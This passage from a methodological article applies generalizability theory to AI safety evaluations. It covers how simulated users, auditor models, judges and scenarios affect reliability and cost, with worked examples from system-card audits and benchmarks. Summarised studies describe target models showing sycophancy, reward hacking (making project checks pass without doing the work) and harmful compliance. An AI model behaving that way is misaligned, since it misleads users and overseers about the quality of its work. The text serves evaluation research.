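A real pilot with few interlocutors would estimate σ²(mi) poorly, and the predicted coefficient depends heavily on it. If the true value were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the last design's coefficient would be 0.76, not 0.84. The choice between the two middle designs depends much less on a precise estimate. Going from one interlocutor to four subtracts 0.75 × σ²(mi) from the error variance, while going from forty scenarios to ten adds 0.075 × σ²(ms). The design with four interlocutors is therefore better whenever σ²(mi) is more than a tenth of σ²(ms).

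### The ceiling on adding scenarios

As the number of scenarios grows, every term with nₛ in its denominator shrinks towards zero. Two terms have no nₛ, and they set the highest coefficient that any number of scenarios can reach:

ceiling = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mj)/nⱼ)

With one interlocutor and one rater, this is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.71. Forty scenarios already give 0.68, so adding a thousand more would raise it by only 0.03.

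| Interlocutors | Ceiling with 1 rater | Ceiling with 3 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Stanford AIMS Lab gives 0.90 as an example target and notes that test items and raters can substitute for each other only up to a point. In this example, a single rater can reach at most 0.87, even with unlimited interlocutors and scenarios. Three raters can reach 0.90 with five interlocutors, but only 0.899 with four interlocutors.

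Ordinary error bars don't show how much the choice of user and judge limits precision. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios with one simulated user and one judge, and calculates uncertainty from the variation between scenarios. In this example, any difference between two models above 0.09 marks would look significant. But for a claim about other users and judges, the minimum detectable difference is still 1.11 marks, about twelve times as large.

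### Treating the interlocutor as fixed

An evaluator can also raise the coefficient by treating the one simulated user in the small design as a fixed facet. That user's interaction with the models (0.10) then counts as signal instead of error. The signal rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the error falls from 0.256 to 0.156, and the coefficient rises from 0.61 to 0.76. The ten conversations are the same, but the result now applies only to how the models would compare in other scenarios with that simulated user.

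This calculation is right for a developer who tests successive versions of a model against one simulated user to catch regressions, or for a company whose chatbot will negotiate with one particular booking agent. For claims about how the models treat users in general, 0.61 is the right figure.

Many evaluators fix the interlocutor unintentionally by using one simulated user and one judge, so their G-study counts σ²(mi) and σ²(mj) as part of the model component. Here that component becomes 0.56, and the coefficient is 0.56 / 0.656 = 0.85. The ceiling also disappears, so adding scenarios pushes the coefficient towards 1.

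### A different interlocutor in each scenario

The designs so far pair every interlocutor with every scenario. An alternative is to give each scenario its own interlocutor and test every model on the same pairs. Ten scenarios then include ten interlocutors without adding conversations, and σ²(mi) contributes less error as the number of scenarios grows. In the example, the coefficient for ten conversations rises from 0.61 to 0.71. For forty conversations it reaches 0.82, compared with 0.77 for four interlocutors crossed with ten scenarios. NCME's example of a writing test shows a similar but smaller gain, from 0.74 with the same two raters for all three prompts to 0.76 with a separate pair for each prompt.

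However, such data cannot separate the interlocutor's effects from the scenario's. It therefore makes sense to cross interlocutors and scenarios in the pilot, which has to estimate the components, and to spread them out in the main evaluation, which only has to average over them.

Ten personas played by one driver model are also not independent interlocutors. Suppose half of σ²(mi) comes from the persona and half from the driver model. With a single driver, the ten-conversation design gives 0.65 instead of 0.71, because averaging over personas does not reduce the driver's half. Evaluators can rotate several driver models across the scenarios, as long as they pair every target model with the same driver in any given scenario.

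### Finding the cheapest design

If a conversation costs c and a rating costs d, a crossed design costs nᵢnₛnᵣ(c + nⱼd) per model. Current prices help in estimating the ratio of c to d. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

In a ten-turn chat with user messages of 100 tokens and replies of 400, both models reread the conversation so far at every turn, so they read about 46,000 tokens and write 5,000 in total. At those prices the chat costs about 60 cents. A judge that reads the transcript once and writes 1,300 tokens of reasoning costs about 10 cents.

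In the example, the relative error must be 0.10 or less for the coefficient to reach 0.80. A search through the possible crossed designs gives the cheapest one for each number of raters.

| Raters | Interlocutors × scenarios | Conversations per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 11 | 77 | $53.90 |
| 2 | 5 × 6 | 30 | $24.00 |
| 3 | 4 × 6 | 24 | $21.60 |
| 4 | 4 × 6 | 24 | $24.00 |

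The best design has four interlocutors, six scenarios and three raters. A design with one interlocutor cannot meet the target, however many scenarios, runs or raters it has, because σ²(mi) alone uses up the whole error allowance of 0.10.

All of these designs have one run per cell. For the same number of conversations, adding scenarios reduces run noise as much as repeating runs does, and it also averages out the scenario interactions. Repeat runs are worthwhile in the pilot, where they separate run noise from interactions, or when good scenarios are scarce.

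With human raters at a hypothetical $5 per rating, the cheapest crossed design that reaches a coefficient of 0.80 has two raters, five interlocutors and six scenarios, and costs $318 per model. If three raters each take two of the scenarios, so that every transcript gets one rating, the cost falls to $168 and the coefficient is 0.81. Each rater must mark every model's transcripts in their scenarios, since otherwise a severe rater would penalise only some of the models.

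Giving each scenario its own interlocutor also makes the evaluation cheaper to run. Twelve such pairs with three model judges reach 0.81 for $10.80, half the price of the best crossed design. But they require twelve personas and twelve scenarios, while the crossed design requires four personas and six scenarios. With ten models in the comparison, the crossed design is cheaper overall once each persona or scenario costs more than about $8 to write. At these prices, writing and checking the test material will usually cost more than running it.

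### When a score has to meet a limit

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its average sycophancy score is below 4. A lenient judge that lowers every model's score without changing the ranking can still bring an unsafe model under the limit. Decisions that compare a score with a fixed limit therefore require the absolute error and the dependability index.

In the small design, the absolute error has a standard deviation of 0.66 marks, so a model whose universe score is exactly 4 would score 3.2 or lower about 11% of the time. In the design with four interlocutors and three raters, the standard deviation is 0.38 marks and the chance is about 2%. Rater severity is still the largest single source of error in that design, and only adding raters can reduce it.

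The index summarises a whole group of models, and a limit far from most of their scores is easier to apply than one in the middle of them. For a decision about a single model, it is more useful to compare the distance between its score and the limit with the standard deviation of the absolute error.

Comparisons between separate evaluations also need the absolute error. If one model's score comes from last year's test and another's from a new test with different interlocutors, scenarios and judges, the main effects no longer cancel. For the small design, the minimum detectable difference rises from 1.40 to 1.84 marks. The same applies within one evaluation if each model has its own set of users. A developer who changes the auditor or the judge should therefore rerun the older models instead of reusing their published scores.

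### Reading a system card as a D-study

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about the testing of a new model. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic compared an early version of the model with other developers' models using Petri 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the auditors, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each transcript. Each target went through 362 investigations, which matches Petri 2.0's 181 seeds run once with each of two auditors. In D-study terms there are two interlocutors, 181 scenarios, one run and three raters:

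σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/2 + σ²(ms)/181 + σ²(mj)/3 + (σ²(mis) + σ²(run))/362 + σ²(e)/1,086

The seeds contribute very little error here, since σ²(ms) would have to be about ninety times as large as σ²(mi) to contribute as much. With the invented components from the worked example, the coefficient is 0.85, and the auditors and judges account for 96% of the relative error. The design with four interlocutors, ten scenarios and three raters had almost the same coefficient, 0.84, with only 40 conversations. Four auditors with 90 seeds each would raise it to 0.89 with about the same number of conversations as the current design.

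Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit with its own scenarios, and has changed the design between cards. For Mythos Preview, it ran about 1,150 scenarios with Mythos Preview itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails as investigators (its term for auditors). Each investigator also judged its own sessions. In September 2026, Anthropic used about 2,100 scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.1, with Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it as investigators and Mythos 5 as the only judge. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a newer card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, also has a section on the automated audit.

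The table applies the same invented components to all three designs. The coefficients show how the designs compare under those assumptions and do not estimate the audits' real reliability.

| Audit | Scenarios | Auditors | Judges | Conversations or sessions per model | Coefficient with invented components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0, Mythos Preview card | 181 | 2 | 3 | 362 | 0.85 |
| Internal, Mythos Preview card | about 1,150 | 2 | 2, each judging its own sessions | about 2,300 | 0.83 |
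| Internal, Mythos 5.1 card | about 2,100 | 2 variants of one model | 1 | about 4,100 | 0.71–0.78 |

The last row gives a range because the two investigators are closely related. The coefficient is 0.71 if they behave alike, and so count as one interlocutor, and 0.78 if they differ as much as two unrelated models. Under these assumptions, the audit ranks models less reliably than the Petri comparison despite having eleven times as many sessions, because it has one judge instead of three and its auditors may be less varied. Its thousands of scenarios are still useful for finding rare behaviours that 181 seeds would miss.

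The real interactions may be much smaller. If σ²(mi) and σ²(mj) were a tenth of the invented values, all three coefficients would be above 0.95. Anthropic's Mythos Preview audit provides some evidence of this. The choice of investigator changed the precise findings but not the overall trends between models, and no metric showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model with one investigator and significantly better with the other. That rules out large reversals between those models, but it is a weak test for models with similar scores, because an interaction could change their order without either difference being significant.

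Calculating a generalizability coefficient for such an audit requires σ²(m), σ²(mi), σ²(ms), σ²(mj), σ²(e) and the sum of σ²(mis) and σ²(run) for each scored behaviour. The sum is enough because, with one run per cell, the formula divides both variances by the same number. A dependability index also requires σ²(i), σ²(s), σ²(is) and σ²(j). The cards' audit results are averages with 95% intervals, and none of these variances can be recovered from them.

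For the Petri comparison, a much shorter table would be almost as useful. It would give each model's average for every combination of auditor and judge, which is six numbers per behaviour. These averages would show both important interactions, and the other terms are small after so much averaging. The internal audit for Mythos Preview cannot separate the auditor's effect from the judge's because the two always changed together. Having each judge also score the other's sessions would separate them without new conversations. The Mythos 5.1 audit would need a second judge, but that judge could score just a random sample of the transcripts.

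Such data would support claims about rankings better than claims about absolute levels. With ten target models and two auditors, the model-by-auditor interaction has nine degrees of freedom, and its true variance is probably between about half and three times the estimate. The auditor main effect has only one degree of freedom however many models are tested, so the data put almost no upper limit on its variance. With three judges, the true variance in judge severity could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to forty times as large. An absolute claim such as "below 2 out of 10" would therefore need many more auditors and judges than a ranking would.

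## Simulated users and auditors as a source of variation

The calculations so far treat the interlocutor as a single facet, but a simulated interlocutor has several parts: a persona, a driver model, instructions (what the driver should aim for, how hard it should press and when it may stop) and sometimes resources (documents, code or past transcripts it can consult). An evaluator can change any one of these while keeping the others fixed.

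A lonely widower played by Claude and the same widower played by GPT-5 have the same persona but different drivers (the models playing him). Even with the same persona and driver, instructions to ask for gardening advice create a very different test from instructions to fall in love with the chatbot. Evidence about the persona, driver or instructions is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

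### Four personas with one driver

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the persona matters in a benchmark that tests whether a model encourages users who start to treat it as a friend, a partner or a substitute for other people. The four personas are Jamie, a 22-year-old computer science student; Sofia, a 34-year-old office manager who writes fiction; Priya, a 41-year-old lawyer; and Ray, a 58-year-old widower. Claude Sonnet 4 plays all of them because smaller models tended to break character in pilot tests.

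Each persona appears in five conditions. The user gradually comes to treat the model as conscious, grows attached to it, depends on it for decisions, does all three, or (in the control condition) does none. Each of eight models went through every combination of persona and condition five times, giving 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. A judge scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the user's behaviour) on seven signals, six of which count towards an overall score.

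Singh and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 7,516 scored replies, with the target model, the condition and their interaction as fixed effects, and persona and run as random effects. The fixed effects together explained 42.8% of the total variance.

| Source | Share of total variance | Share of random-effect variance | Share of random variance in conversation averages |
|---|---|---|---|
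| Model, condition and their interaction | 42.8% | – | – |
| Persona | 1.8% | 3.1% | about 10% |
| Run | 10.3% | 18.0% | about 61% |
| Residual | 45.2% | 78.9% | about 29% |

The residual is the variation between replies within a conversation. It includes any rise in scores as the user escalates, because the statistical model has no term for turn number. Most comparisons use a conversation's average score, and averaging removes much of this variation. The last column gives each source's estimated share of the variation in these averages, assuming that replies vary independently and that a conversation has 9.4 scored replies, the mean in this data. The persona's share rises from 3% to about 10%, which is still small compared with the run's share.

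#### What the persona figure leaves out

The 3.1% is a main effect, which measures whether Ray, for example, draws higher scores than Jamie across all eight models. The interaction between persona and model matters more for ranking models, but the statistical model doesn't include it. If Ray drew unusual scores from one model, most of that variation would appear under "run". The run component of 18% therefore combines chance differences between repetitions with every interaction that involves the persona. The 800 released transcripts could separate the two, since each combination of model, persona and condition has five repetitions.

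Indirect evidence suggests that the interaction is modest. Singh and colleagues compared each pair of models across the 20 combinations of persona and condition. The difference was significant for 24 of the 28 pairs, including all 12 that matched a Claude model with another developer's model. A large interaction would have made such consistent differences unlikely. The comparison doesn't show whether another persona would change the order of models with similar scores.

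Four personas also give a very imprecise estimate of the variance. Under the assumptions from the earlier example of sampling personas, the true variance could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to fourteen times the estimate, or between 1% and 31% of the random-effect variance.

Before collecting data, Singh and colleagues decided to call the persona effect negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. The ratio was about 20% for the overall score and 24–26% for its three component scores, so the effect was not negligible for any of them. The 3% share of variance and the 20% ratio of standard deviations describe the same result, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

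The personas could vary in tone and circumstances but much less in persistence, which may be one reason for their small effect. In every escalating condition, the instructions gave the character a deep need to escalate and told the driver to continue when the chatbot pushed back. Each persona also had its own opening message (Jamie asks for help with a computer science concept, and Ray makes small talk), so the persona component includes any effect of the opening topic.

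#### Instructions mattered more

With the same driver and the same four personas, changing the instructions from control to combined escalation raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score by 0.85 points on the 0–3 scale, GPT-5.3's by 0.24 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.02. This is a large interaction between model and instructions. An evaluator who used only the control instructions would have missed most of the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

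The instructions also let the driver end a conversation early if the model had clearly refused or had conceded everything. In the escalating conditions, the driver ended 71 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 80 conversations because the model had clearly refused, and 74 of Gemini 3 Flash's 80 because it had conceded everything. The driver therefore influenced how much of each conversation the judge could score. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by filling in the missing turns in two ways. The highest-scoring model's average rose from 7.1 to more than 9 times the lowest-scoring model's, but the order of the models hardly changed.

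#### Two judges, different conclusions

Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 (which had also played the user) and GPT-5.2, scored every transcript. The rank correlation between their overall scores was 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but within a single tested model's conversations it averaged only 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The pooled correlation is higher because the tested models differ greatly and both judges detect those differences. When a model's scores are all close together, there is much less variation for the judges to agree on.

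The lower figure is the relevant one for testing whether escalation changes a model's behaviour, because that test compares conversations of the same model. Singh and colleagues ran 24 such tests, one for each model on each of the three kinds of escalation. Claude Sonnet 4's scores showed a significant increase in 22 tests and GPT-5.2's in 12. The two judges' scores disagreed on whether the effect was significant in 10 tests, and on its estimated direction in 7.

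Most of the disagreement between the judges comes from the bottom of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to 9%. GPT-5.2 usually gave a 1 instead, so its average in the control condition was 1.21, compared with 0.29 from Claude Sonnet 4. This left escalation less room to raise GPT-5.2's scores. The two judges still put the eight models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest models falls to 2.4 times with GPT-5.2's scores. The ranking is therefore much better supported than the size of that difference or of any effect.

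In Singh and colleagues' evaluation, a Claude model played the user and was also the main judge, and the two Claude models tested had the lowest scores. Favouritism by the judge can't fully explain this, because the order was nearly the same when GPT-5.2 was the judge. The simulated user could still have contributed, since the conversations weren't repeated with one from another developer. In EIBench, each simulated user gave its own model a higher score.

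### Changing the driver model

Driver models can have much larger effects than the persona component above suggests. In the FIGS data, changing the driver doubled the average rate of cold replies. This was mostly a main effect, but *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found a case where the driver changed the difference between two targets.

Bloom is an open-source tool that generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour, plays them out with a target model and scores the transcripts. In one test of the tool, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and scored all the transcripts, while four different models served as the driver, which plays out the scenarios with the target. For each behaviour, the targets were an ordinary Claude model and the same model with a system prompt that gave it an unusual habit. For a habit called "increasing pep", the two targets' average scores differed by only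 about 1 point when GPT-5 was the driver, compared with about 6 points with the other three drivers.

A gap that shrinks from 6 points to 1 is an interaction. If the four gaps are taken as 6, 6, 6 and 1, the method from the earlier worked example gives an interaction variance of about 3.1, including any noise, and a variance of about 10.5 between the targets. Gupta and colleagues designed these targets to be different, and this is the most striking example they report, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary comparisons. But they show that relying on a single driver can be badly misleading, because an evaluator who used only GPT-5 would have found almost no sign of a habit that was clearly present.

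Gupta and colleagues had the impression that Opus 4.1 worked best for eliciting behaviour in conversation and GPT-5 for simulating complex technical environments. The best driver may therefore depend on the type of scenario, and evaluators who pilot only with chats could select the wrong one for an evaluation of coding agents.

The model that writes the scenarios can also matter. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 politically themed questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. Many evaluations use one model both to write the scenarios and to play the user. Changing that model changes both the scenarios and the simulated user, so evaluators can't tell from the scores alone which change had the effect.

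Simulated users built on related models may behave alike. With GPT-4o as the assistant and the same 65 maths and coding tasks, *Flipping the Dialogue* reports an average score of 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2% with GPT-4o mini and 57.4% with the purpose-built UserLM-8b. An evaluator who had tried only the two GPT models would have seen a difference of about one point and concluded that the choice of simulated user hardly matters. Part of the gap between the GPT models and UserLM-8b arises because UserLM-8b added requirements that were not in the original task far more often than GPT-4o did (44% against 1%).

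#### The user's language

An evaluator can also keep the same model as the simulated user and change the language it writes in. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, did this on τ-bench, with six models as simulated customers and four as customer-service agents. One of the agents sometimes "collapsed", which Chen defined as giving at least five near-empty replies in a row without using a tool.

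| Tasks | Collapse rate with English-speaking users | Collapse rate with Chinese-speaking users |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| Airline | 9.7% | 4.3% |

Switching the user's language to Chinese made collapses about twice as common in retail tasks and less than half as common in airline tasks. The two effects differ by 12 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 16), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The main effect of language would be close to zero because it averages these opposite results. The other agents never collapsed in either language, so the effect also depends on the agent. The user's language had no clear effect on overall success rates.

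Chen's main experiment crossed all six drivers with all four agents on 30 retail tasks, in two languages and with three repetitions, for 4,320 conversations. This is the design needed to estimate the interaction between agent and driver, which other researchers could calculate from the individual conversation records that Chen released.

### Middling scenarios are the least stable

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied little when a scenario almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and most when its average score was near the middle of the scale. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with five slightly different versions of each of ten scenarios. They think the mid-scale scenarios are so finely balanced that a small difference in the conversation can change the result in either direction.

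Part of the pattern follows from the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores with an average of 5.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 4.5, if half are 1 and half are 10. With an average of 1.5, the standard deviation can't be higher than about 2.1. The average also limits the variance of pass/fail results, p(1 − p), which is greatest when the model fails half the time.

A single figure for run noise therefore overstates the noise in some scenarios and understates it in others. An evaluator who has a limited set of scenarios and wants to repeat some of them will gain most from repeating those with middling failure rates. These are often also the most useful scenarios for comparing models, since a scenario in which every model fails, or none does, cannot separate them. Choosing scenarios that separate models well therefore tends to increase run noise too.

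The overall rate of a behaviour can be stable even when results for individual scenarios are not. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models on four behaviours, and the share of conversations that showed the behaviour usually varied little between sets. But Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator throughout, so these results do not show whether the rates would be stable with a different evaluator.

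### Auditors and their resources

Auditor models have more freedom than most simulated users, because they invent much of the situation as well as the user's messages. *Audit tools of the trade* tested whether giving a Petri auditor extra material changes the results. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. Each pairing had 20 conversations for each behaviour and type of material, and the final score was the average of three judges' ratings from 1 to 10.

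All the scenarios involved a coding assistant. Sycophancy meant approving a faulty code change under pressure from the user, reward hacking meant making a project's checks pass without doing the work, and harmful compliance meant carrying out a harmful request that came up during ordinary work. The auditor had either no extra material, a real open-source codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark.

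The codebase and the transcripts moved reward-hacking scores in opposite directions. With Grok as the auditor, the codebase lowered Grok's average score from 4.8 to 1.3 and DeepSeek's from 3.9 to 1.8. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, both averages were already below 2, so the codebase could not lower them much. Transcripts raised the average in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the transcripts may have contributed little. In a follow-up that described reward hacking differently, transcripts made no difference, while a library of codebases again lowered scores in three of the four pairings. The effect of a resource therefore depends on the instructions given with it.

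#### Separating the auditor from the target

The statistical analysis gives each auditor-target pair its own effect, because both models shape the conversation. This is a reasonable way to test whether the extra material has the same effect in every pair, and the effect differed between pairs for all three behaviours. But the analysis doesn't show whether the auditor, the target or their combination is responsible. The differences between the four pairs have three degrees of freedom, one each for the auditor, the target and their interaction, and treating the pair as a single factor tests all three together.

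The published averages are enough to separate them for sycophancy and reward hacking. In the table below, a positive gap means DeepSeek scored worse than Grok.

| Behaviour and material | GPT-5.6 audits DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 audits Grok | Grok audits DeepSeek | Grok audits Grok | Gap with GPT-5.6 as auditor | Gap with Grok as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, none | 5.70 | 3.35 | 7.40 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 5.05 |
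| Sycophancy, codebase | 4.10 | 5.00 | 6.50 | 2.80 | −0.90 | 3.70 |
| Sycophancy, transcripts | 7.08 | 4.67 | 7.62 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 5.22 |
| Reward hacking, none | 1.68 | 1.70 | 3.85 | 4.78 | −0.02 | −0.93 |
| Reward hacking, codebase | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.32 | −0.19 | 0.46 |
| Reward hacking, transcripts | 4.81 | 6.12 | 7.02 | 9.07 | −1.31 | −2.05 |

Without extra material, the choice of auditor affects reward hacking scores much more than the choice of target does. Scores average 2.6 points higher with Grok as the auditor, while the two targets differ by about 0.5. The reverse is true for sycophancy, where the targets differ by 3.7 points on average and the auditors by about 0.4.

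Average sycophancy scores differed little between the two auditors, but the difference depended on the target model. DeepSeek scored higher with Grok as the auditor than with GPT-5.6, while Grok scored lower when it audited itself, so the gap between the two targets was 2.7 points wider with Grok as the auditor. Based on the published intervals for the four averages, the 95% interval for this increase is about 1.0 to 4.4 points.

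With the codebase, Grok appears more sycophantic than DeepSeek when GPT-5.6 is the auditor, but less sycophantic when Grok is the auditor. The 0.9-point gap with GPT-5.6 could easily be chance, so this isn't firm evidence of a reversal. The gap changes by 4.6 points between the two auditors, with an interval of about 2.6 to 6.6, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

For the sycophancy scores without extra material, the estimated variance components are about 5.9 for stable differences between the targets and 1.6 for the interaction between target and auditor. With the codebase, they are 0 and 5.0. The comparison between the two targets is therefore fairly dependable in the first setup but not in the second, even though the auditors are the same. Each estimate has only one degree of freedom, so these figures describe this pair of auditors and give almost no information about how much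 auditors vary in general.

One of the four pairings has Grok auditing itself. With only two auditors and two targets, any special effect of self-auditing can't be distinguished from an ordinary interaction between auditor and target. Such an effect would not be simple leniency, since Grok gets its lowest sycophancy scores when it audits itself but, except with the codebase, its highest reward-hacking scores. Using GPT-5.6 as a target would have added a second self-pairing for comparison, but the researchers left it out because they expected high costs and many refusals.

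For harmful compliance, even this much separation is impossible because the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 as an auditor unless it had the codebase. Only Grok's audits cover all three setups. DeepSeek scored 1.3 points worse than Grok without extra material and about 4 points worse with the codebase. Since these figures come from a single auditor, they combine the difference between the targets with the target-auditor interaction. Blocked conversations also aren't missing at random. If an auditor's safeguards stop the most harmful scenarios, the remaining ones are milder than the evaluator intended.

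The researchers recommend trying several auditors in a pilot. In their data, the importance of the auditor varied with the behaviour and the resources, which suggests piloting each behaviour separately, with the same resources as in the main evaluation.

### When simulated users depart from their instructions

A model playing the user does not always follow the evaluator's instructions about what that user should be like. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared every customer message in 50 τ-bench Airline conversations with the instructions given to GPT-4o, which played the customer. In 11 conversations (22%), the customer departed from the instructions by being too proactive, contradicting them, leaving out details or misunderstanding something. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 35%. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may make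 fewer such mistakes.

A departure doesn't always change the result, and Kim and colleagues note that the agent could still complete the task. If these errors are equally common with every target, they add run noise and perhaps raise or lower all the scores somewhat. Errors that depend on the target's behaviour are more serious because they create an interaction.

*Flipping the Dialogue* includes two tests of this kind. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. The simulated user is supposed to remain someone who needs help. GPT-4o did so in 39% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 80% and UserLM-8b in 94%. In the remaining cases, the simulated user tried to answer its own question. In the other test, the assistant offers to help with something else, and GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time.

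A driver with these habits would help weak targets more than strong ones. It may give the answer to a target that gets stuck and asks for it, and it may not object when a target changes the subject. The scores would then understate the difference between weak and strong targets consistently from run to run.

Evaluators can reduce some of this variation through the simulated user's instructions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user "anchors", which are objectives to pursue at particular turns, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message. The simulated user still chooses the words. In a test with 48 scenarios and three targets, coverage of a scenario's objectives differed between repeated conversations 6% of the time with anchors and 19% of the time without. Telling the simulated user to try to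 make the model fail had a less certain effect. The rate of detected failures rose from 35.9% to 39.8%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −4 to 12 percentage points.

Anchors make the conversations more comparable because every target faces the same key moments, but two drivers may still handle those moments differently.

### One simulator for every model

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user for all ten target models, with the same prompts and settings each time. They chose it from six candidates after five experts, who did not know which model was which, rated each candidate's realism in ten scenarios. The full benchmark has 4,854 scenarios, and each target has one conversation per scenario, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

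The main argument for this practice is fairness. Every target faces the same simulated user, so the user's main effect cancels out of every comparison. A single simulator is also easier to validate than several, and a benchmark that keeps it fixed can add new models without rerunning the old ones.

But the same simulator may be harder for some targets than for others. If its style of argument suits one model better than another, that advantage will recur in all 4,854 scenarios. This is the model-by-interlocutor interaction, which a design with one simulator can neither estimate nor average out. In ImpactBench, the simulator is also one of the ten targets, as is Claude Opus 5, so any tendency to treat the simulator's own model family differently would directly affect the ranking. The experts' ratings can't rule this out, because a realistic user may still be easier for some models than for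 others.

The benchmark's error bars do not cover variation between simulated users either. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculate them by resampling the metrics while keeping the saved conversations, so every resample contains the same simulated user.

A fair comparison requires every target to be tested with the same set of simulators, but that set can contain more than one. Using three simulators with all ten targets is as fair as using one, and it also allows the interaction between simulator and target to be estimated. The two additional simulators need not run every scenario. Replaying a random tenth of ImpactBench's scenarios with them would add about 9,700 conversations, a fifth of the current total. Each target's pass rate with each simulator would then have a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect an interaction with a standard deviation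 of roughly the same size.

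## Human interlocutors and how well simulated users stand in for them

Evaluators who use simulated users usually want to know how a model behaves with people. Checking whether results from simulated users predict this requires conversations with real people. One problem with these conversations is that, in most live studies, the person who chats with the model also rates it.

Suppose Maria gives model A 80 points out of 100 and model B 50, while Tom gives A 50 and B 80. Perhaps A was patient with Maria and curt with Tom, which would be a model-by-interlocutor interaction. Or A may have behaved the same way with both, and Maria likes its style more, which would be a model-by-rater interaction. The ratings would be identical either way. The main effects are confounded too, because a user who gets good answers out of every model gives high ratings, as a generous rater does. Recruiting more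 participants doesn't separate these effects, since each new person adds both.

The remedy is to have other raters score the same transcripts. If these outsiders also find A better with Maria and B better with Tom, the difference lies in the conversations, and if they see no difference, it lies in Maria's and Tom's tastes. Each outsider has to read transcripts from many users and all the models, or differences in the outsiders' severity will again be mixed up with differences between users. This works well for traits that an outsider can recognise, such as sycophancy, but less well for satisfaction, where the evaluator wants the user's own opinion.

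### A nearly complete G-study with 530 people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of rating. It follows up PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people rated opening replies from up to four models and then continued with only the one they had rated highest. Most of each conversation was therefore with a model the person already liked. In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned, and this time each talked to every model.

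All four models come from Meta's Llama family. The base model is an ordinary Llama with 8 billion parameters. The pooled model has extra training on the preferences of all PRISM participants, and the personalised model also learns a separate representation of each participant's preferences. The prompted model has no extra training but gets a description of the user in its system prompt.

Each participant completed four trials: one on any topic they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each trial they wrote one opening message, which went to all four models, and then continued each conversation separately without knowing which model was which. At the end they ranked the four models and rated each from 0 to 100. This produced 8,473 of a possible 8,480 conversations.

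The study is therefore very close to a fully crossed G-study of people, models and topics. On average, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the base model, the pooled model 4.3 points above it and the prompted model 3.6 points below it. Kirk and colleagues published the variance between participants and the residual variance, and the other two figures in the table follow from the published differences between averages.

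| Source | Variance in preference ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 18 | 3% |
| Topic | about 3 | less than 1% |
| Person | 144 | 22% |
| Residual | 476 | 74% |

The variance between people is about eight times the variance between models, but it cancels out of the comparison because every participant rated every model. Based on the variances, a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 requires about 105 people if each has one conversation with each of the four models, compared with about 550 if each tries only one model.

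#### What one conversation per combination leaves mixed together

Each participant talked to each model about each topic only once, so the residual combines the three-way interaction, run noise and any inconsistency in how a person uses the rating scale, and these can't be separated. Participants also wrote their own opening messages, so the effect of a topic on a particular person includes the effect of that message.

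The released data could be used to estimate the interaction between person and model, because each participant talked to each model on four topics. The published analysis has no term for this interaction, so it is also left in the residual. This matters little for the large differences between models, because even if the whole residual were person-by-model interaction, the coefficient with 530 people would still be about 0.95.

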